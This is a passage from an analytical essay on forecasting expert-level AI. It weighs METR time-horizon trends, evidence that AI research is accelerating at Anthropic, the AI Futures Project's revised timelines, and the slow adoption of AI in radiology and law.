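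Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If the formula for horizons still holds, horizons double about every 3.8 months at the first rate and every 3.3 months at the second. The formula may not hold, because Ho and colleagues fitted it to models with horizons of a few hours at most.

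The ECI is a single number, so it also hides differences between kinds of work. Claude models did better than their overall capability score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a benchmark that used images. The ECI can therefore measure how fast AI is improving in general, but not how close AI is to matching experts in a particular profession.

### A forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted the best model's 50% horizon at the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing that trend would give slightly under 20 hours by December. Recent growth might have been faster, so Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th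 percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

The result depended heavily on the choice of doubling time. Two weeks later, METR published a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. At that rate, a time horizon of five hours in late November 2025 would grow to about 42 hours by the end of 2026, just beyond Cotra's 80th percentile. With a doubling time of 89 days, it would grow to about 115 hours.

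In February METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, already halfway to Cotra's median for December, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By then the slow trend since 2019 would have reached about 6.5 hours and the fastest trend about nine. Both figures are inside the interval, so this measurement could not show which trend was right.

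Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally either, and relied more on the results for individual tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Elsewhere, AI agents had written a C compiler and converted a large game to run on a new system. These jobs would take one person weeks or months, although the agents' instructions were unusually precise.

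On 5 March, within seven weeks of making the January forecast, Cotra called it much too conservative. Cotra no longer found it very plausible that AI would still fail at half of all 24-hour tasks after another ten months of progress, and raised the guess to over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Growth from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling time of about 3.3 months, close to the fastest in METR's table. Cotra had extrapolated carefully and made a sensible allowance for error, but the forecast came to seem too low, mainly because the long-run doubling time was too slow for recent models.

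### From a time horizon to a date

To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster needs the present horizon, the doubling time and the horizon that expert work requires. If the horizon starts at *h* and doubles every *D* months, it reaches *h* × 2^(*t*/*D*) after *t* months. Setting this equal to the required horizon and solving for *t* gives

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

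A work-month is about 167 hours, 13.9 times the present horizon of 12 hours. Reaching it takes 3.8 doublings, or 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months. A work-year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or 30 months. The table also includes a work-week and two other doubling times, with waits counted from February 2026.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
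|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 5 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 11 months | 15 months | 27 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 30 months | 52 months |

If the task horizon doubles every four or seven months, it reaches a work-month or a work-year sometime between spring 2027 and spring 2030. Even a perfectly smooth trend therefore leaves a range of more than three years, because nobody knows which horizon is equivalent to expert work. For example, a lawyer may draft a contract in a day and spend four years on a lawsuit.

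Cotra gives a reason to think that the shorter horizons may be enough. People can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among themselves, because each step depends on the one before, but they already split months-long projects into pieces and write down how the pieces fit together. Cotra suspects that most large software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, AI agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could manage one another through a project of any size. The horizon would grow from 12 hours to 80 in 11 months if it doubled every four months, or in 19 months if it doubled every seven.

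Cotra thinks splitting a long project into small parts probably won't work completely. People who understand the whole project make better decisions about its parts, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months. Much professional work probably has the same difficulty. A doctor can divide years of a patient's care into appointments, but has to remember what the earlier ones revealed.

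Requiring more reliable work also makes the forecast date later. GPT-5's horizon was about 5.5 times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. METR finds that horizons at the two rates grow at similar speeds. If this ratio persists, requiring 80% success delays the date by 2.5 doublings, which is 10 months if horizons double every four months and 17 months if they double every seven. Uncertainty about the starting point matters even more. The two ends of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon are 3.6 doublings apart, or 15 and 25 months at the same doubling times.

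However, a forecaster who sets the required horizon ten times too low will be wrong by only 3.3 doublings, or about one to two years. A horizon of one work-year would arrive after 2035 only if the doubling time lengthened to 16 months, more than twice METR's slowest estimate. Someone who expects expert-level AI around 2050, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does, therefore has to believe either that horizons will grow much more slowly or that success on METR's tasks poorly predicts success at other work.

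### Objections to the measurements

The most immediate weakness is a lack of long tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less. The new set of 228 tasks includes 31 longer ones, but METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Adding long tasks does reduce the uncertainty, and for Opus 4.5 the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

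Saturation can make a trend understate progress as easily as exaggerate it, because the best models may be far better than the tests can measure, though critics sometimes treat it as a sign of exaggeration. The newest points on the chart are therefore the least precise, even though they should be the most informative about the next two years.

The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both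 are tenfold increases.

This affects any trend line that starts in 2023. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes that March, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour by February 2025, so most of the growth came in the easy stretch. A forecaster who assumes the same pace for longer tasks may be too optimistic. But progress did not slow afterwards. In the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the horizon grew from 60 minutes to 320, doubling about every 113 days. That comparison uses only two models, but all of the growth came after the easy stretch.

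Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. METR treats each time as exact, even where it comes from a handful of attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. That would move a forecast by five months if horizons double every four months, or by eight months if they double every seven. The doubling time could also change if more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

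For law and medicine, the most serious objection is that METR's tasks come mostly from software. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. METR also likens its human completion times to those of a new employee or a freelancer. An experienced professional who already knows the client and the history of a case would often need less time, so an eight-hour horizon would often cover less than eight hours of that person's work.

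Clear scoring criteria also make the tasks easier. AI did worse on METR's messier tasks, and its results fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The November update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in medicine, where a doctor may not learn for years whether a treatment was right.

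OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

An extrapolator can reply that a lower starting level only delays the date. Suppose AI's horizon in legal work is a hundred times shorter than in software. Legal work would then be 6.6 doublings behind, which is 27 months if horizons double every four months and 47 months if they double every seven. The reply depends on legal horizons growing as fast as those in software. If the legal horizon started at a hundredth of 12 hours and doubled once a year, it would take more than ten years to reach a work-month.

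## The view that AI research by AI will speed progress up

Anyone who extends a trend assumes that the causes of past progress will keep working at the same rate. That assumption fails if AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. A better model helps researchers finish the next one sooner, and the next one speeds them up again. AI companies want this to happen, and OpenAI has publicly set a target of building an AI research intern by September 2026. If the feedback is strong enough, doubling times shrink, and dates extrapolated from past trends are too late.

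AI has to speed research up a lot for progress to accelerate, because research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. Suppose the next doubling of AI's abilities needs 20% more research than the last one, while AI makes research a third faster. The doubling then takes 90% as long as the last one (1.2 ÷ 1.33). If AI makes research only 10% faster, the doubling takes 109% as long (1.2 ÷ 1.1), and progress slows. A person can therefore agree that AI is useful to researchers and still doubt that progress will keep accelerating.

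If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, *n* doublings take

*D* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n*−1)) = 10*D* × (1 − 0.9^*n*)

The table applies this to time horizons, again starting from 12 hours in February 2026, with a first doubling of four months.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
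|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 15 months | 13 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 30 months | 22 months |
| 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.7 | 51 months | 30 months |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, AI reaches tasks that take a person a career in the time it would need to reach year-long tasks at a constant doubling time. But it reaches tasks that take a month of work only two months sooner. Feedback of this strength changes a forecast of expert-level AI in 2050 much more than a forecast of it next year.

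The formula fits infinitely many doublings into the first 40 months, so the acceleration must stop before then, but the formula doesn't predict when. METR's data up to March 2025 favoured steady exponential growth, so any evidence that doubling times are shrinking has to come from later data.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of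 its models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR adds that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

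The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of doing the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

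METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues also put the speed-up due to AI at 1.7 times. The same share of METR's low and high figures would be 1.2 and 2.4 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. AI was still mostly assisting researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although staff described "signs of life".

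AI research mainly improves algorithms, but much of AI progress comes from extra chips, so doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve more than twice as fast. Effective compute is a measure that combines the two. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines it as the increase in computing power that would have produced the same gain without new algorithms. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms are worth another threefold, so that effective compute grows 12-fold. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, better algorithms would be worth ninefold a year and effective compute would grow 36-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is only 1.4 times as fast as before. To double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve 3.3 times as fast.

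METR had also thought a clear acceleration unlikely because of diminishing returns and dependence on computing power, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening. Most of the project's staff changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence, but some disagreement remained.

Evidence about individual employees is less reliable. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even a fourfold speed-up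 across all activities was very unlikely with an earlier model.

Output figures have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that the eightfold increase still implies more than twice the research output per person. The calculation assumes the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

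Readers cannot check METR's main conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and METR states that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carried a statement from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

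Anthropic did not control METR's main conclusions, and METR had reason to be careful with them. But even with full access, METR could not settle how much AI had contributed, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The report is good evidence that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising faster, but much weaker evidence of how much of the rise was due to AI.

It also measures a faster pace rather than a pace that keeps increasing. If the speed of progress doubled once and then held steady, a 20-year wait would become ten years, and that alone would be no reason to expect expert-level AI next year. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in its final view.

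### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's research group, has built its forecasts around this feedback. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes month by month how AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and then speeds up research until superintelligence arrives around the end of the year. The group has since changed both its dates and the milestone it emphasises.

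Most of the group's 2026 forecasts are about an Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a more demanding milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Neither milestone requires skill in law or medicine, unlike what the group calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats top experts at virtually every mental task.

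| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 in the scenario | March 2027 in the scenario |
| Winter 2025–26 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

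The dates from winter to August are medians, whereas the scenario followed a single course of events, so the first two rows are not strictly comparable. The last change is larger than it looks because the milestone became harder. In August, Lifland gave even odds that an Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030, but less than three months later thought the harder milestone would probably arrive by January 2028. The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

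The group also compares actual events with its scenario. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By August the estimate was 70–90%. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives about 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that becomes 35 months, or March 2028. At 70–90%, it becomes 26 to 33 months, or between late spring and the end of 2027.

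These grades are a useful check on a forecast that many people dismissed as science fiction, but they cover only the period before AI takes over coding. The scenario becomes extreme after that, and a good early record does not show that the later part is right. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI meant reality was five months ahead of the scenario on that one measure.

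### Is the method too sensitive to its latest input?

Some of the reasons for each revision are better than others. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues cited new models and METR's new set of tasks, which both suggested that horizons were growing faster. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon that an Automated Coder needs, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a constant doubling time of four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by 1.6 doublings, or just over six months. His median moved by about a year and a half, so roughly a third of the change came from his new opinion of the horizon an Automated Coder needs.

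By August the group had become dissatisfied with time horizons, partly because it was unclear whether any horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them *u* times as fast, the extra speed is *u* − 1, and the simplest version of the method assumes that this doubles at regular intervals:

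waiting time = doubling time × log₂((*u* required − 1) ÷ (*u* now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed would then have to grow 19-fold, which takes 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His overall median was six months earlier because he also used other methods.

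The forecast is weak because it depends on how much AI already speeds up AI research, which nobody has measured well. Changing that estimate alone, and keeping Kokotajlo's other two, moves the date by two and a half years.

| Present speed-up in coding | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Bottom of the range in METR's experiment | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 times | Top of the range in METR's experiment | Spring 2029 |
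| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 times | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | Autumn 2027 |

Both sources have flaws. In February, METR (2026) warned that its experiment probably understated the speed-up, because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions. Kokotajlo's figure lies between the two, which is reasonable, but the result rests on judgment even though it is presented as a calculation.

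Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest influence on the November revision. They tried several simple extrapolations, which gave dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched a speed-up of 1.7. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them use data or staff estimates from the same company.

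Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding progress up by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who starts at 4% needs evidence that is 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it is not to reach even odds. Evidence that is only ten times as likely raises the chance to 29%. METR's report gives a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, and most of its evidence is hidden, so it may not be strong enough to justify moving to even odds. But the forecasters never relied on the model alone, and a surprise this large is also a reason to distrust the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with it and reached no firm conclusion.

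The three revisions of 2026 all went in the same direction, whereas a forecaster who overreacts to every new input should often have to reverse course. This pattern fits the explanation that the winter forecasts responded too little to evidence that progress was speeding up. The group had also been open about its uncertainty. In August, Lifland's 80% range for an Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030. Moving the dates forward in November was therefore sound, but the size of the move depended too much on one uncertain number. Someone who uses these forecasts should give more weight to the ranges than to the latest median, which has twice moved by more than a year within four months.

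### Objections to the feedback argument

Progress might have sped up without much help from AI, because AI companies have spent rapidly growing sums on chips, staff and data. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026 did far better than the trend predicted. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic had used more computing power than usual for it. If so, later models might return to a slower pace. A jump like that can be mistaken for a lasting acceleration. If a company gains six extra months of progress from one unusually large model and otherwise improves at the old rate, it makes 18 months of progress in a year, so its average pace is 1.5 times the old one.

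METR's study answers part of this objection, because it included internal models more recent than Mythos and found no faster growth in training compute that could explain the result. But spending can help in other ways, for example by paying for more experiments or for people to write training tasks. Using AI for research also costs money, because thousands of AI agents need many chips. Even if AI causes most of the speed-up, the speed-up may last only as long as the budget for running AI keeps growing.

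Better training methods could also explain faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI's abilities and attributes it to reasoning models. Those models came from a new idea that owed little to AI doing research. However, METR's baseline runs until October 2025, about a year after the first reasoning model, so it already includes much of that gain.

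Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and AI that writes code instantly does not make the training run any faster. If half the time in a research project goes on waiting for experiments, research could at most double in speed, even if AI did everything else instantly. The AI Futures Project answers that AI with better research taste than people, meaning more skill at choosing which experiments are worth running, would learn more from the same number of chips. This is plausible, but it depends on AI becoming good at a kind of judgment that is difficult to test, and in July Ord still saw little evidence that AI had this ability. Anthropic redacted most of METR's findings about bottlenecks, which might have settled much of the argument.

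The feedback is strongest where AI companies can measure success quickly. METR's doubling comes from a benchmark index that favours checkable tasks, and METR was less certain what it meant for broader, less well-specified work. The doubling may also be an underestimate, since METR notes that real-world effects have sometimes grown faster than the index. But faster research does not shorten a lawsuit or the wait to learn whether a patient survives five years. If AI has to learn from such outcomes, some of the delay will remain no matter how many researchers AI replaces.

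Lifland and colleagues evidently expect that delay to be short. They think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 and give roughly even odds of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, which leaves at most a few months between the two. Their forecast makes sense if automated researchers can quickly find a way for AI to learn a profession from existing records and a few examples. If learning a profession takes real practice, Ord's guess of six months to 20 years for reaching a senior level is more relevant.

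Doubling the pace of progress would cut a 27-month gap between legal work and software to about 13 months, but only if legal skills sped up as much as coding did. If only coding sped up, the gap would widen, and AI could be doing most of the research at Anthropic while lawyers still had to check the contracts it drafted.

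## The view that professional practice changes more slowly than AI

Time horizons and benchmark scores measure what AI can do. Before patients or clients notice any difference, somebody has to build a usable product, a hospital or law firm has to buy it, an insurer has to cover it, and the staff have to change how they work. People who hold the fourth view think these steps take longer than improving the models. They conclude that forecasters shouldn't use benchmarks to date when AI will take over professionals' work.

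Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that professional practice changes more slowly than AI in a July 2026 lecture, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He describes four stages: new capabilities, products that use them, early adoption, and adaptation, in which organisations rearrange themselves around the technology. He expects adaptation to take decades and thinks it has not really started, even in software. He cites the electrification of factories as a precedent. Owners first tried replacing their steam boilers with electric generators without changing anything else, which did not work. It took 40 years to develop factories whose layout took advantage of being able to send power wherever it was needed, with workers hired and trained to suit.

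If Narayanan is right, faster AI progress brings the date forward by less than one might expect. Suppose AI will be able to do a profession's work in four years, and organisations will then need another ten to adapt. Doubling the pace of AI progress cuts the total from 14 years to 12. But the ten years are a guess, and the adoption of electricity may be a poor guide to them, because factories needed new buildings and machinery, while a law firm can start using new software the day it comes out.

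### What separates ability from use

Most professional jobs combine many tasks, and AI that speeds up one of them leaves the others unchanged. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2012 study of three hospitals, where radiologists (the doctors who interpret medical scans) spent 36% of their time reading images. The rest went to supervising examinations, talking to other doctors, teaching and similar work. If AI read every scan instantly and the other work per scan stayed the same, each radiologist could handle 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.56, times as many scans. Demand would have to rise by 56% to keep them all busy, which is less than the 60% growth in scans per 1,000 insured Americans between 2000 and 2008.

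However, the 36% applies only to hospital staff. A reader of Mousa's article commented that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. For a radiologist who spends 90% of the day reading scans, the same calculation gives ten times as many scans, and demand is unlikely to grow that much.

Much of what experienced professionals know is unwritten. A junior lawyer learns by watching which clients want a short answer and which opponents are bluffing, but AI trained on documents can learn only what somebody wrote down. Lee (2026) adds, in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, that workplace goals may change during a project. Even written facts may be hard to assemble. In GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), the radiologist Pouyan Golshani points out that a decision in internal medicine may depend on notes,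 test results, prescriptions and earlier visits, all stored separately. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding, a mistake nobody who knew about the operation would make.

The slow feedback that makes medical work hard to train on is a problem in law too. A badly drafted clause may do no harm until the parties have a dispute ten years later, and a client who settles never learns what the court would have decided. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* identifies the most troublesome cases as those in which it is hard to tell whether AI has done well and failure would do serious harm. Sometimes the results could be measured but are not. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only three had been evaluated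 on patient outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has effects. Their evidence for the chasm includes an experiment in which AI agents attempted open-ended research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers firmly rejected. Similarly, models in METR's November tests failed to design a single useful evaluation.

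Both results are good evidence of a gap, but they don't show that it is growing. Showing that would take repeated measurements of open-ended work, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to make.

Unwritten knowledge and slow feedback delay the development of expert-level AI. Liability, licensing and the habits of organisations can delay its use once it exists, so they matter only to forecasts about use.

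Liability is one obstacle to using AI for diagnosis without a doctor. According to Mousa, diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Their contracts now often cover only scans that a licensed doctor has reviewed. A developer can remove this obstacle by accepting liability itself. The developer of IDx-DR, a program that checks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, promises to reimburse clinics for damages if the program misclassifies a patient, provided the clinics followed the FDA's conditions exactly. If a company advertises expert-level AI but won't accept liability for it, that is some evidence that the company doesn't fully trust its product.

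Licensing barriers are harder to overcome with money. The FDA requires much stronger evidence for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor. Developers also need new approval when they retrain a model, so products lag behind the best AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Ángel Morales, a Spanish radiologist interviewed in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, says European law requires a radiologist to supervise diagnostic AI effectively. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI, which give lawyers some protection too.

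Governments can change these rules. In August, the FDA (2026) invited comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, and suggested testing their competence in a way loosely modelled on doctors' training. Comments were due by 19 October, so the FDA was still a long way from letting such systems practise alone. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who treat obstacles like these as permanent. They agree that clinical trials would hold up drugs discovered by AI, but ask how to make the trials faster. Forecasters should likewise treat the length of the delay as uncertain.

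### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Radiology is the best-known test of this view because of a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. *Is the singularity near* includes his next remark, which people often leave out: "It might be ten years".

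The economist Gans recalls in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that the other speakers on stage did not object to Hinton's remarks. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on how hospitals work.

The prediction about ability came true for some tasks almost at once. CheXNet, released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most later models were built to detect one finding in one type of image, and Mousa estimates that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer accounted for about 60% of the models but only a minority of scans.

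A much broader model appeared in September 2026, just within Hinton's longer deadline. RADAR, from Alibaba's DAMO Academy and several partners, looks for 146 findings in 18 parts of the abdomen. The developers' summary, *RADAR*, says the model learned from more than 400,000 CT scans and the reports doctors had written about them, so specialists did not have to label each image. *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a news report by 澎湃新闻, describes a comparison on scans from 300 patients in which RADAR did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists, including eight of the 11 senior ones.

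Radiologists normally consider symptoms, medical history and laboratory results as well as the scan. RADAR's developers say it is for research only and want prospective clinical studies before hospitals rely on it, according to Qazinform's *Alibaba’s AI detects cancer from CT scans*. Abdominal CT is also only one part of radiology. Hinton was therefore wrong about five years, but ten years was a reasonable forecast for AI to match experts at reading one difficult kind of scan.

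Regulators did not hold back AI products that assist doctors. GigHz reports that the FDA authorised about two AI devices a year from 1995 to 2014 and 331 in 2025. Radiology accounted for 1,094 of the 1,430 authorisations by the end of that year. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, puts the total for all fields at about 1,600 by September 2026.

Meanwhile the demand for radiologists grew.

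| Measure (United States) | Figure |
|---|---|
| Active radiologists | Up about 10% in the ten years to 2026 |
| Training posts offered | 1,208 in 2025, a record |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year |
| Open job advertisements | 7,469 in May 2026, of which 1,470 were more than 60 days old |

The training figure comes from Mousa and the others from Quiroz-Gutierrez. Some accounts also cite growth of 26%, but Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* gives this as a forecast for the next 30 years. If medical schools and hospitals had taken Hinton's advice, the shortage would now be worse, because radiologists take years to train.

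In May 2025, Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly when he predicted AI would replace radiologists and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. This is a defense of his prediction but not of his advice to stop training radiologists, since a hospital that needs them for other work still has to train them.

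He was more candid in June 2026, in remarks quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). He said he had not realised that cheaper, faster readings would lead doctors to order more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who "never talked to people" and spent all his time interpreting images.

Hinton's point about demand has a precedent. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 98% more productive at reading CT scans within a year. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs and faster results made whole-body scans of injured patients common. However, an ageing population and wider health insurance also raised demand for radiologists over the past decade. The number of radiologists might have grown more without AI, so the increase does not show that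 AI creates work for them.

Gans argues that people in other jobs should worry less because radiologists, whose job looked unusually exposed to AI, are thriving. But radiologists had protections that many workers lack, including licences, insurers' rules and Medicare's requirement that a physician read the scans. Content moderators had none of these, and Mousa notes that machines make 94% of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram.

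### Reasons why the delay may be short

People can bypass professionals, because a licence restricts who may practise but doesn't stop anyone from asking a chatbot about a rash or a lease. Professions could lose work this way even if no hospital or law firm adopted AI, and figures for employment or approved devices would be slow to show it. But people can't bypass professionals for everything, because a chatbot cannot perform a scan, sign a prescription or represent someone in court. Work can also move to another profession. Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante, told Xataka that emergency doctors use AI to read scans because radiologists are scarce, and that their diagnoses improve.

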